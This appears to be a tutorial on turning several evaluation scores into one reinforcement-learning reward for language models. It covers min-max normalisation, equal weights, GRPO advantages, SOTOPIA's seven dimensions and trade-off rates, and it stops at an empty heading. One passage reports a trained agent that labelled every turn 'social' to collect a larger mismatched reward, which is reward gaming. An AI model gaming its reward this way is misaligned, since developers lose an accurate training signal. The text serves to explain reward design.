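# Combining Several Evaluation Scores into One Reward: Min-Max Normalisation, Equal Weights and Their Pitfalls

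## From several scores to one reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and feedback. The system does something, a scoring procedure assigns that behaviour a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-reward behaviour becomes more common. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the behaviour is text, such as an answer, a computer program or one side of a conversation.

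A reply to a customer might solve the problem and still be rude, so developers often score the same text separately on several aspects of behaviour, called dimensions, such as factual accuracy or politeness. The training algorithm usually takes one number per response, so developers have to combine these scores, and each dimension tends to have its own numerical scale. A common method is to rescale every score to run from 0 to 1 and then take the plain average.

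### Why developers score more than one thing

The judge is whoever or whatever assigns the scores. It can be a person, a program that checks an answer against a key, or a second language model with written scoring instructions. The raw score is the number the judge gives on the dimension's own scale.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known case of a missing dimension. The Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right tags. The model's accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, which neither reward penalised. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward based on the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target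 language. This made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer text they can read.

Conversation needs even more dimensions. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *SOTOPIA*, point out that people who pursue a goal in a conversation are also trying to keep a relationship intact, save money, learn things, guard secrets and follow social rules. If a judge scores only whether an agent sold its car for enough money, an agent that lied and insulted the buyer can get full marks. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, add the more practical reason that several narrow questions are easier for a language-model judge to answer reliably than one broad question about how good an utterance was.

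### Why training needs a single number

The model being trained is called the policy. For a given prompt, it defines a probability distribution over responses, so some texts are more likely than others. A language model builds a response out of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) treats each choice of the next token as an action of the policy. Training changes the model's parameters, and with them these probabilities. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) contrasts this kind of training with ordinary fine-tuning on example texts, where the model learns to predict the next token of a given answer. Feedback on whole responses can also show the model what to avoid.

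Training usually aims to maximise the expected reward, which is the average reward over the prompts and the responses that the policy would produce. This only makes sense if rewards can be ordered. Suppose one reply in a negotiation gets the deal but gives away a secret, while another keeps the secret but loses the deal. Their scores don't determine which reply should become more likely, because each scores higher on one dimension. A rule that settles this by turning each reply's scores into one number is called a scalarisation, and the resulting number is a scalar reward.

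Some researchers think one number is enough in principle. The "reward hypothesis" holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accepting this hypothesis means giving up on representing goals that cannot be compared or have no common measure. David Silver and three co-authors defended the single number in 2021, arguing in part that it can represent a weighted combination of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies to them, disputing their view that methods with several separate rewards are only for special cases.

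In practice, most language model training uses a weighted combination of rewards. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), one reward can represent correctness, format, safety and user preference together only if developers reduce them to a weighted sum, and this situation is the default for general-purpose models. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which multiplies each reward by its weight, adds the results, and only then compares the response with others.

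### From reward to advantage

That comparison matters because a reward of 0.7 might be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. The algorithm therefore works with the advantage, which is the reward minus the expected reward for that prompt. An older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates the expected reward with a second model. This model is typically about as large as the policy, so training and storing it takes a lot of compute and memory.

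Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the second model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward. The group had 64 responses in that paper and 16 in the training of DeepSeek's R1. For response *i* in a group of *G* responses with rewards *r*, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

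where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards typically lie from their mean. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) spells out one way to compute it: square each reward's distance from the mean, average the squares over the group, and take the square root.

Suppose four responses to one prompt have scalar rewards of 0.63, 0.69, 0.71 and 0.77. Their mean is 0.70, so the distances from the mean are −0.07, −0.01, +0.01 and +0.07. The squares of these distances are 0.0049, 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0049. Their average is 0.0025, and its square root is 0.05. Dividing each distance by 0.05 gives advantages of −1.4, −0.2, +0.2 and +1.4.

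The sign of the advantage sets the direction of the update, and its size sets the strength. Training pushes the probability of the fourth response up strongly and that of the third up a little, and it pushes the other two down in the same proportions. When the reward arrives only at the end of a response, every token gets the same advantage, even if the response starts well and ends rudely. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and it usually includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

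Each advantage depends on the rest of the group. The response with a reward of 0.71 gets a positive advantage only because the others average slightly less, and in a group with a mean of 0.80 its advantage would be negative. The advantage also doesn't show how a response scored on each dimension. The reward of 0.77 could come from a polite reply that half solved the problem or from a rude one that solved it completely, and the advantage would be +1.4 either way.

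### The seven SOTOPIA dimensions

SOTOPIA, the environment that Zhou and colleagues built, is a good place to see the recipe at work because its scales differ so visibly. Two agents play characters in a scenario, and each has a private goal, such as selling a car for no less than $3,400. They take turns speaking, gesturing or acting until one of them leaves or they reach 20 turns. The judge then scores each agent on seven dimensions:

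- Believability, knowledge and goal completion run from 0 to 10. They cover how natural and in character the agent was, how much new and important information it gained, and how far it achieved its goal.
- Relationship and financial benefit run from −5 to 5. A negative score means that the relationship got worse or that the agent lost out materially.
- Secret-keeping and social rules run from −10 to 0. Zhou and colleagues left out positive scores because they regard keeping secrets and following rules as a baseline for any agent.

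These are the stated ranges, the lowest and highest values that the scoring instructions allow. A zero is therefore the worst possible score for goal completion, a neutral score for relationship and the best possible score for secret-keeping.

The dimensions can also conflict, since giving away a secret can build trust and so improve a relationship. In the original study, human annotators and the language model GPT-4 did the scoring, using the same questions. The humans agreed with each other only moderately (0.503, where 1 is perfect agreement), and GPT-4 approximated their scores better on goals, finances and relationships than on the other dimensions. Any such scoring error carries over into the reward.

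### The average, worked through

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ALSO*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, turn the seven scores into one reward with this formula:

$$r = \frac{1}{7} \sum_{m=1}^{7} \frac{d_m - d_m^{\min}}{d_m^{\max} - d_m^{\min}}$$

Here *d* is the raw score on dimension *m*, and the minimum and maximum are the ends of that dimension's stated range. Yu and colleagues instead use the lowest and highest scores in their data. The fraction is min-max normalisation, which subtracts the minimum from the raw score and divides the result by the span, the distance between minimum and maximum. The one seventh in front is each dimension's nominal weight, meaning the weight written in the formula.

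*SOTOPIA-RL* provides a real example in one row of its results, for a model of about 7 billion parameters. The model was trained by behaviour cloning, which means learning to imitate example conversations, in this case by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The scores are averages over conversations in SOTOPIA-hard, a set of 14 difficult scenarios, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Dimension | Stated range | Raw score | Calculation | Normalised score |
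|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 9.01 | 9.01 / 10 | 0.901 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 2.49 | (2.49 + 5) / 10 | 0.749 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | 3.37 | 3.37 / 10 | 0.337 |
| Secret-keeping | −10 to 0 | 0.00 | (0.00 + 10) / 10 | 1.000 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | −0.06 | (−0.06 + 10) / 10 | 0.994 |
| Financial benefit | −5 to 5 | 0.56 | (0.56 + 5) / 10 | 0.556 |
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | 6.76 | 6.76 / 10 | 0.676 |

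The normalised scores add up to 5.213, and dividing by seven gives a reward of about 0.745. The formula only shifts, divides and adds, so averaging the raw scores over conversations first, as here, gives the same result as computing a reward for each conversation and averaging those.

The raw scores in the same row average 3.16 on a scale from about −4.29 to 5.71, so the result is better than the plain average makes it look. Each of the seven scores has a range of 10 points, so the reward equals the raw average divided by ten, plus 3/7 (0.316 + 0.429 = 0.745). An agent with a raw score of zero on everything, including its goal, would still get a reward of 0.429.

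Secret-keeping and social rules supply 1.994 of the 5.213 points behind the 0.745, or 38%, because the model rarely revealed secrets or broke social rules. Goal completion supplies 13%. A score's share of the reward can differ from its influence on training. If every response in a group keeps its secrets, that part of the reward is the same for all of them and cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean.

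### What the number is for

Li and colleagues keep the language model's parameters fixed and use the reward to guide its choice of conversation strategy. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to generate a pool of 12 strategies, such as offering a small concession early or mirroring the other side's last move. Each turn, their system picks one and appends it to the description of the agent's character. A language-model judge scores the turn on the seven dimensions, and the formula turns the scores into a reward. A small neural network learns to predict that reward for every strategy from the conversation so far. The system is then more likely to pick strategies with higher predictions, with recent turns counting most.

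On SOTOPIA-hard, this raised the overall score from 3.02 to 3.53. An average of normalised scores cannot exceed 1, so these figures are on the raw scale and cannot be compared with the 0.745.

A combined score of this kind can also serve as a reward in training. Yu and colleagues trained their own agent with GRPO on an average of its normalised scores on three dimensions. *PrismaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code that produces images, normalises the scores from a list of criteria, aggregates them into one score, and computes the advantage within a group of responses.

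Anyone who adopts the recipe makes four separate choices, perhaps without noticing. The first is the end points used to normalise each score. ALSO's formula uses −10 to 0 for secret-keeping, although the average scores of the models that Yu and colleagues tested on SOTOPIA-hard all lie between −0.71 and 0. The second is the weights, and giving each score one seventh is also a choice. The third is the combining rule, which need not be addition. In *PrismaCoder*, a program that fails to run gets a reward of 0, and *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) infers one underlying quality from the whole pattern of verdicts instead of summing points. The fourth is the training algorithm. If every gap between rewards doubled, ALSO's selector would favour its preferred strategies more strongly, whereas GRPO would divide by a standard deviation twice as large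 and produce the same advantages as before.

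## Min-max normalisation and the choice of end points

Min-max normalisation, $(d - d^{\min})/(d^{\max} - d^{\min})$, maps a raw score *d* to 0 at the lower end point and to 1 at the upper end point. For a single dimension this is only a change of units, like converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. But when a developer adds several dimensions together, the choice of end points can determine which of two responses gets the higher reward.

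Statisticians who rank countries faced this problem long before chatbot developers did. A ranking of countries by technology might combine patents per person with average years of schooling, which are on different scales, as a developer's seven scores can be. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, published in 2008 by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), is a guide for people who build such rankings. It covers min-max normalisation and several alternatives, and most of its warnings also apply to rewards.

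### What the formula keeps and what it changes

Within one dimension, the formula keeps the order of the scores and their relative distances. Raw scores of 2, 4 and 8 become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 with end points of 0 and 10, and 0, 0.33 and 1 with end points of 2 and 8. In all three sets, the gap between the second and third scores is twice the gap between the first and second. Ratios between scores can change, since 8 is four times 2 but the second pair of end points turns them into 1 and 0. The formula also removes the original units, so it makes no difference whether a profit is in dollars or cents.

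Subtracting the minimum shifts every response's reward by the same amount, so it cannot change a ranking. But dividing by the span acts as a hidden weight, because in an average of *M* dimensions, one extra raw point on a dimension raises the reward by 1 / (*M* × span).

Suppose a judge scores politeness from 0 to 10 and a test scores accuracy from 0 to 100. If the reward is the average of the two normalised scores, each dimension has a nominal weight of one half, but one politeness point adds 0.05 to the reward and one accuracy point adds 0.005. Ten points of accuracy therefore raise the reward as much as one point of politeness, and whether they should is a value judgement. Adding the raw scores instead would also involve a value judgement, because it would count one point of accuracy as much as one point of politeness.

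### Equal spans in SOTOPIA

All seven SOTOPIA ranges cover 10 points, so the reward in the worked example equalled the raw average divided by ten, plus 3/7. The 3/7 comes from subtracting the minimums (−5 twice and −10 twice), which adds 30 points that are then divided by 10 and by 7. Normalisation therefore doesn't change how conversations rank. It is also pointless for GRPO here, because shifting or rescaling every reward by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged.

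The scale of the reward matters for the strategy selector that Li and colleagues built. Each turn, their system multiplies every strategy's running score by 0.9 and adds the newly predicted reward. It then picks strategies with probabilities proportional to *e* raised to ten times the running score. Suppose the network predicts 0.75 for one strategy and 0.74 for another on each of ten turns. The first strategy is then about 1.9 times as likely to be picked as the second. On the raw scale, the gap would be 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the first strategy would be about 670 times as likely to be picked, unless the developers also lowered the multiplier of ten.

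Two papers on SOTOPIA contain an error that shows how little the starting point of a range matters. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists financial benefit as running from 0 to 10 instead of −5 to 5, and so gives the range of the overall score as −25/7 to 45/7 instead of −30/7 to 40/7. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026) repeats both incorrect ranges. Both papers report the plain average of the raw scores, which the error doesn't affect. Normalising with the wrong range would lower every reward by 0.5/7, or about 0.071, without changing any ranking. The behaviour-cloned model's reward, for example, would fall from 0.745 to 0.673.

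A wrong lower end point can still cause problems outside the average. In an example from Yu and colleagues' instructions to human annotators, a man buys a friend a boba tea to persuade him to watch a comedy, and gets −1 for the small expense. With end points of 0 and 10, that −1 becomes −0.1. Code that cuts off everything below 0 would then treat the price of a tea and the loss of a house the same way. A judge who believed that the scale started at 0 couldn't record a loss at all.

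A wrong span can change rankings. Suppose one conversation scores 3 on financial benefit and 5 on goal completion, another scores 0 and 7, and they are equal on everything else. With the correct ranges, the two normalised scores add up to 1.3 for the first conversation and 1.2 for the second. If a developer enters −10 to 10 for financial benefit, the span doubles and each point of financial benefit counts half as much. The sums become 1.15 and 1.2, so the second conversation ranks higher.

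This mistake is easy to make because a paper can give two ranges for the same score. Wang, Chong and colleagues use a reward for following a chosen strategy, which runs from 1 to 5 in their main text and from 0 to 5 in their scoring table. After normalisation, one point would be worth 0.25 on the first range and 0.20 on the second. The paper leaves this score unnormalised and multiplies it by another score, for not repeating earlier wording. When scores are multiplied, a scale's starting point can also change which response wins. A response with scores of 3 and 0.6 gets 1.8 and loses to one with scores of 2 and 1, which gets 2. If the first scale started one point lower, the two responses would score 2 and 1 on it, the products would be 1.2 and 1, and the first response would win.

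One of their experiments also suggests what can happen when two rewards aren't put on a common scale. Their reward for progress towards the goal runs from 0 to 1, while their reward for following the strategy runs from 1 to 5. In one variant, the model labelled each turn as goal-oriented or social, and the label determined which reward applied. After about 50 training steps, the model labelled every turn social and so received the strategy reward. Its goal score on SOTOPIA-hard ended at 7.05, slightly below the 7.11 it had before reinforcement learning. The researchers name reward scaling as the likely cause, but they didn't rerun the variant with matched scales. Their explanation is plausible because the lowest strategy reward equals the highest goal reward.

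### Stated and observed ranges

A developer who uses the stated range fixes the end points before seeing any responses. The same raw scores then get the same reward, whatever the other responses score. The drawback is that the responses may occupy only a small part of the range. The handbook's version of min-max takes the end points from the data instead, which the handbook notes widens the differences on any indicator whose values lie close together.

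The widening can be drastic. Yu and colleagues report average scores on SOTOPIA-hard for ten ways of training the same model. Believability ranges only from 8.81 to 9.01, while knowledge ranges from 3.37 to 6.06. A good test case is to compare two of the ten, behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning in which every utterance gets the whole conversation's goal score.

| Training method | Believability | Knowledge | Average with stated ranges | Average with observed ranges |
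|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 9.01 | 3.37 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Same reward for every utterance | 8.81 | 4.14 | 0.65 | 0.14 |

With the stated ranges, the second model wins because it learned more from its conversations. The first model wins easily with the observed ranges, because a believability gap of 0.20 points, which few people would notice when reading the conversations, then counts as the whole distance from worst to best.

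Yu and colleagues chose observed ranges for their own reward. They score single utterances. A language model estimates how much an utterance contributed to the outcome on a dimension, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and they multiply this by the whole conversation's score. They then min-max normalise these products separately for each dimension, with the lowest and highest products as end points. They don't specify whether these end points come from one conversation or from the whole data set. Suppose two conversations end with goal scores of 9 and 2, and each contains one utterance with a contribution of 1/3 and one with a contribution of 1. The products are 3 and 9 in the good conversation and 0.67 and 2 in the bad one. If each conversation has its own end points, both pairs become 0 and 1, and the goal score cancels out. If all four utterances share the same end points, the results are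 0.28 and 1 for the good conversation and 0 and 0.16 for the bad one. Only end points from many conversations fit the purpose of multiplying by the conversation's score, which is to make utterances in failed conversations count for less.

With observed ranges, a third response can also reverse the order of two others. For example, on two dimensions with stated ranges of 0 to 10, suppose response A scores 10 and 4, response B scores 6 and 8, and response C scores 0 on both. The observed range is 0 to 10 on the first dimension and 0 to 8 on the second. A's normalised scores are 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75. B's are 0.6 and 1, which average 0.80, so B ranks above A.

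If C scores 6 instead of 0 on the first dimension, the observed range shrinks to 6 to 10. A still gets 1 and 0.5, for an average of 0.75, but B now gets 0 and 1, for an average of 0.50. A wins by 0.25, although neither A's nor B's raw scores have changed. C's reward stays at 0 even though its raw score rose by six points.

The ranking of A and B reverses because C's score changes the span of the first dimension. A leads B by four points on that dimension and trails by four on the second. With C's original score, the first span is 10, so A's lead normalises to 4/10 and its deficit to 4/8. When C's score rises, the first span falls to 4 and the lead becomes 4/4. With the stated ranges, the lead and the deficit both normalise to 4/10, and A and B tie at 0.70 whatever C scores.

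When a training run takes its end points from each group of responses, the end points change from group to group. The combined reward can then rank the same two responses in one order in one group and in the reverse order in another, which trains the model in opposite directions.

### Outliers, drift and zero spans

The handbook's main warning about min-max normalisation is that a single extreme value can distort a whole indicator. In 1,000 conversations, for example, secret-keeping scores might all lie between −1 and 0, except for one agent that reveals everything and scores −10. That conversation widens the observed range from 1 point to 10, so a one-point leak in any other conversation lowers the normalised score by 0.1 instead of 1.

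Developers can guard against this by taking, say, the 1st and 99th percentiles as end points and setting any score beyond them to the nearer end point. This works well if the extremes are scoring errors. If they are real, a bad leak and a catastrophic one end up with the same score, and the difference between them may be what the developer cares about most.

End points taken from the starting model's conversations can go out of date quickly, because training is meant to change the scores. Country rankings have a milder form of this problem. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, the average knowledge score on SOTOPIA-hard rose from 3.37 after behaviour cloning to 5.53 after reinforcement learning, while the secret-keeping score fell from 0.00 to −0.26.

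Suppose the scores on a dimension ran from 2 to 5 before training, and the model now produces a response that scores 6. The developer can let the normalised score rise to 1.33, which keeps rewarding progress but means that scores no longer stay between 0 and 1. Capping the score at 1 keeps the range but removes any incentive to go beyond 5. The developer can also move the upper end point to 6, but then a score of 5 drops from 1 to 0.75 and older rewards no longer match newer ones. The handbook describes the same problem for rankings that run over several years, where new data can shift the minimum and maximum and the compilers then have to recalculate the old figures.

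Wang, Li and colleagues vary the end points with the score before each reply. A language model scores progress towards the goal from 0 to 10 before and after the reply. They divide a gain by the distance left to 10, divide a loss by the distance down to 0, and map the result onto the interval from 0 to 1, with no change at 0.5. Going from 8 to 9 covers half the remaining distance and gives a reward of 0.75, while going from 2 to 3 covers an eighth and gives about 0.56. Falling from 8 to 7 gives about 0.44, so from a score of 8, a one-point gain changes the reward four times as much as a one-point loss. The mapping preserves the order of replies to the same message but not the relative distances between their scores.

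When the researchers used absolute scores instead, the goal score on SOTOPIA-hard fell from 7.85 to 7.21. This change also removed the comparison with the score before the reply, so the moving end points may not be the only cause of the drop.

The formula also fails when the span is zero. If the score is already 10 and stays there, both the gain and the remaining distance are 0, and 0/0 is undefined. With observed ranges, this happens whenever all the scores are equal. The behaviour-cloned model averaged 0.00 for secret-keeping on a scale that ends at 0, so practically every conversation got a 0.

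When all responses in a group have the same score, the denominator is zero, and developers need a rule for handling it. A common one is to add a tiny number to the denominator. This makes every normalised score 0, so a group of responses that leak nothing gets the worst possible score. The ranking within the group is unaffected, but the result misleads anyone who compares groups or multiplies it by another score. A span that is almost zero causes more trouble in training. If one response scores −1 and the rest score 0, that response is normalised to 0 and the others to 1, as if it had leaked everything.

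Some scales also give higher scores to worse behaviour. Subtracting the normalised score from 1 corrects this. Wang, Chong and colleagues do this with repetition. They measure how much the word pairs in a reply overlap with those in the model's previous reply, from 0 to 1, and use 1 minus the overlap as the reward. Without the subtraction, training would teach the model to repeat itself. A scale with negative numbers isn't necessarily reversed. SOTOPIA's secret-keeping scores are all negative or zero, but higher is still better, so dropping the minus signs would reward the model for leaking secrets.

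### Judges that use only part of the scale

A judge may use only part of the range it is given, for example by rarely scoring below 8 on a scale of 0 to 10. Sometimes the scoring instructions cause this. The prompt in *SOTOPIA-RL* defines an utterance's score as 0 for no effect on the outcome, 1 or 2 for a moderate effect and 3 for a significant one, but also requires scores to lie between 0 and 10. Normalising with 0 and 10 as the end points would give the most important utterance in a conversation a score of 0.3.

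A finer scale doesn't necessarily provide more information. When Yu and colleagues repeated the training with a 10-point scale for these contributions instead of a 3-point one, the goal score was 6.44, down from 6.74.

Judges also differ from each other. Wang, Li and colleagues had three language models score an agent trained with GRPO, on all SOTOPIA tasks and on the hard ones. With GPT-4o as judge, the average goal score was 8.87 on all tasks and 7.44 on the hard ones, a gap of 1.43 points. The gap was 1.55 points with Claude 4.0 Sonnet (8.55 and 7.00) but only 0.53 with Llama 3.1 70B (8.97 and 8.44). The researchers' own method beat GRPO under all three judges, so the rankings held up. But after normalisation with the stated range, a developer who switched from GPT-4o to Llama would shrink the gap between all tasks and hard tasks by almost two thirds without changing any weights.

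Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) address bunched scores in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a paper from Huawei. They train a model to answer questions about images, and they check each answer against a list of criteria. A program scores some criteria, for instance by counting the edits needed to turn the answer's text into the correct text. On a long text, answers with one mistake and with ten can both score above 0.9, so the difference between them nearly vanishes in the total.

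Their remedy is to stretch the scores within each group of answers to the same question. Plain min-max would go too far. If every answer fails and the scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, it would turn them into 0, 0.5 and 1 and give the best failure full marks. The researchers therefore set a threshold and let it determine the new end points. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule works like this:

| Group | Raw scores | Plain min-max within the group | With the threshold |
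|---|---|---|---|
| All below the threshold | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5 |
| On both sides | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| All above | 0.91, 0.95, 0.99 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.75, 1 |

The rule also covers the case where the span is zero because all the answers have the same score. They all get 1 if that score is above the threshold and 0 if it is below.

The threshold keeps some of the absolute level that plain within-group normalisation discards, but it causes problems near 0.5. A later step in the same method counts any score below 0.5 as a failed criterion. The best answer in a group where every answer fails gets exactly 0.5, so it counts as partly satisfactory. Conversely, an answer with a raw score of 0.91 can drop to 0.5 because the others in its group scored higher. If this happens on two essential criteria, the later step sets the answer's whole reward to 0.

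On 15 image benchmarks, the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than training on the correctness of the final answer, depending on the training data. The method also changed how the criteria were checked and combined, so the gain doesn't show how much the stretching contributed.

### Z-scores and ranks

The best-known alternative to min-max is the z-score, which subtracts the mean of the data and divides by the standard deviation. Like min-max, it keeps the order and the relative distances within a dimension. It has no fixed end points, and it discards the absolute level, since a z-score of 0 means average whether the average is excellent or terrible. An outlier usually distorts the standard deviation less than the observed range, because the standard deviation depends on every score, but the outlier itself keeps a very large z-score. According to the handbook, indicators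 with extreme values therefore have a greater effect on the total, which suits a ranking meant to reward exceptional performance but may not suit others.

GRPO also computes a z-score, but it uses the combined reward within a group. According to *GDPO*, this can give different combinations of rewards identical advantages.

Ranking goes further and replaces each score with its position. The handbook calls this the simplest method and lists its resistance to outliers as an advantage, since an agent that leaks everything just ranks last. But ranking discards the distances between scores. Believability scores of 9.01 and 9.00 end up one place apart, and so would scores of 9 and 0 if no score fell between them. If a judge's small differences are mostly noise, ranking turns that noise into differences of a whole place.

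Neither method prevents the reversal that observed ranges allow. The table gives the average for A and B under each method, with 3 as the best rank:

| Method | A and B when C scores (0, 0) | A and B when C scores (6, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max, stated range | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.70 and 0.70 |
| Min-max, observed range | 0.75 and 0.80 | 0.75 and 0.50 |
| Z-scores | 0.57 and 0.69 | 0.71 and 0.26 |
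| Ranks | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 and 2.25 |

With z-scores the winner changes from B to A, as it does with observed ranges. With ranks a tie becomes a win for A, because B now shares second place on the first dimension. Only the stated range makes the comparison between A and B independent of C, because it is the only method in the table that takes nothing from the data.

The handbook names no best method and advises compilers to choose one with the data and purpose in mind, then test how much the ranking depends on that choice. A developer can run the same test before training by scoring a few hundred existing responses with two or three methods and reading the pairs whose order changes.

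## What adding the scores assumes about comparability

With fixed end points, a third response can't change which of two others scores higher, but the average still involves a value judgement. Any weighted sum sets a rate at which points on one dimension make up for points on another. By choosing end points and weights, a developer also chooses these rates, usually without calculating any of them.

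### The trade-off rate

One raw point on a dimension changes the reward by the dimension's weight *w* divided by its span *s*. The trade-off rate between dimensions *j* and *k* is the number of points on *k* that make up for the loss of one point on *j*:

$$\text{trade-off rate} = \frac{w_j / s_j}{w_k / s_k}$$

Suppose a judge rates helpfulness from 1 to 5, a program counts factual errors from 0 to 20 (fewer is better), and each dimension has a weight of one half. Each point of helpfulness adds 0.5/4, or 0.125, to the reward, and each error subtracts 0.5/20, or 0.025. One point of helpfulness therefore offsets five errors, so a reply with a helpfulness of 4 and five errors gets the same reward as one with a helpfulness of 3 and no errors.

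Now suppose the developer raises the cap to 50, because a few long replies contained more than 20 errors. Each error then lowers the reward by 0.01, so one point of helpfulness offsets 12.5 errors. A model that adds twelve false statements to gain one point of helpfulness now gets a higher reward, although the weights are the same and the developer has not decided to tolerate more false statements.

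Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, argue that most compilers of country rankings wrongly treat weights as measures of importance. They quote an OECD document that recommends giving more weight to the more significant components. But a weight in a sum depends on the units and range of the data, while a component's significance does not.

In their example, a country may lose one percentage point of protected species in exchange for €100 million of extra GDP, which is €100 per person in a country of one million people. If every figure is expressed as a share of the leading country's figure, €100 million is 0.1% of the highest GDP, but €100 is 0.31% of the highest GDP per person. A compiler who switches from GDP to GDP per person therefore has to give it about a third of the weight GDP had, relative to the weight of protected species, to keep the same trade-off.

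In SOTOPIA, all the spans and weights are equal, so every trade-off rate is 1. An agent that leaks something minor and scores −2 on secret-keeping can offset the loss by gaining two points on knowledge.

### Equal steps within a dimension

The trade-off rate is the same all along the scale. In the first example, going from 1 to 2 on helpfulness is worth five errors, and so is going from 4 to 5. This makes sense only if the two steps are equally large.

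Measurement theory, in a scheme Roberts takes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, classifies scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing or adding information. On an ordinal scale, such as places in a race, only the order matters, so any renumbering that keeps the order is as good as the original. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences are also meaningful, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as mass, has a real zero, so only the unit is arbitrary and it makes sense to say that one object is twice as heavy as another.

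A count of errors has a real zero, but a judge's rating from 1 to 5 may be only ordinal, because the numbers often stand for words such as poor, fair, good, very good and excellent. Suppose response A is good on both helpfulness and clarity, while response B is excellent on helpfulness and fair on clarity. With the usual numbers, A averages 3 and B averages 3.5. But if the judge sees a large gap between fair and good and small gaps above that, the numbers 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5 describe those verdicts better. A then averages 4 and beats B, which still averages 3.5.

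Min-max normalisation can't fix uneven steps between scores, since it keeps their relative distances. SOTOPIA's scale for financial benefit shows how uneven the steps can be. In Yu and colleagues' instructions to annotators, buying a boba tea takes one point off the buyer's score. If every point stood for the same amount of money, the lowest possible score, −5, would mean losing the price of five teas. The steps could still be equal in some other sense, such as how much people mind the loss. A developer would have to check this, for instance by asking people whether going from −5 to −4 matters as much as going from −1 to 0.

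### Trade-offs that depend on a third score

A sum also fixes the rate at which one dimension trades off against another, whatever the other scores are. Suppose the dimensions are correctness, detail and politeness. If two replies are equally correct, their correctness terms cancel, so a given gain in detail makes up for the same loss of politeness whether both replies are right or both are wrong.

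Most users would disagree with that. They might accept a curt reply if it explains a correct answer more fully, but they wouldn't give up any politeness for more detail in support of a wrong answer, because that detail is worth nothing to them.

Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) calls the missing property preferential independence. A group of dimensions is preferentially independent of the rest if people's preferences among scores on that group stay the same whatever the other scores are fixed at. When at least three dimensions matter, and some technical conditions such as continuity hold, an additive score can represent someone's preferences if and only if every group of dimensions has this property. Even then, the developer may have to rescale each dimension nonlinearly before adding, so that equal steps in its score have equal value.

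If this property does not hold, no choice of weights will fix the sum. The developer can instead merge the dimensions that depend on each other, for example by having the judge give a single score for "useful detail", or reward detail only when the answer is correct.

### How to ask for weights

If a developer asks colleagues how important accuracy is compared with politeness, their answers can't be used directly as weights, because the question leaves out the range each score covers. In swing weighting, the developer instead asks them to compare the value of moving each score from its worst end point to its best.

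In the example with helpfulness and errors, the developer imagines a reply with a helpfulness of 1 and 20 errors, and decides which problem would be better to fix completely. Suppose the developer chooses the errors and gives the change from 20 errors to none 100 points. The developer then judges that raising helpfulness from 1 to 5 matters 60% as much, so it gets 60 points. Dividing by the total of 160 gives weights of 0.625 for errors and 0.375 for helpfulness, so one point of helpfulness counts as much as three errors.

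If the cap rises to 50 errors, the errors swing becomes two and a half times as large. A developer who thinks each error matters as much as before gives the errors swing 250 points. The weights become 0.81 for errors and 0.19 for helpfulness, and a point of helpfulness is still worth three errors. A developer who sets equal weights is claiming that all the swings matter equally. In SOTOPIA, this would mean that going from the worst possible leak to no leak matters as much as going from learning nothing to a full score for knowledge.

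Munda and Nardo recommend a method that uses smaller changes. The developer takes a reply with a helpfulness of 4 and eight errors, and asks how few errors a reply with a helpfulness of 3 would need to be just as good. If the answer is five, a point of helpfulness is worth three errors. Each comparison gives one equation, so seven dimensions need six comparisons, and the seventh equation is that the weights add up to 1. According to Munda and Nardo, this is the only method that gives the weights in a sum a clear meaning. They concede that it is much harder than rating importance and that it can't be applied when the scores are uncertain, as a language-model judge's scores usually are.

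### Adding without a common unit

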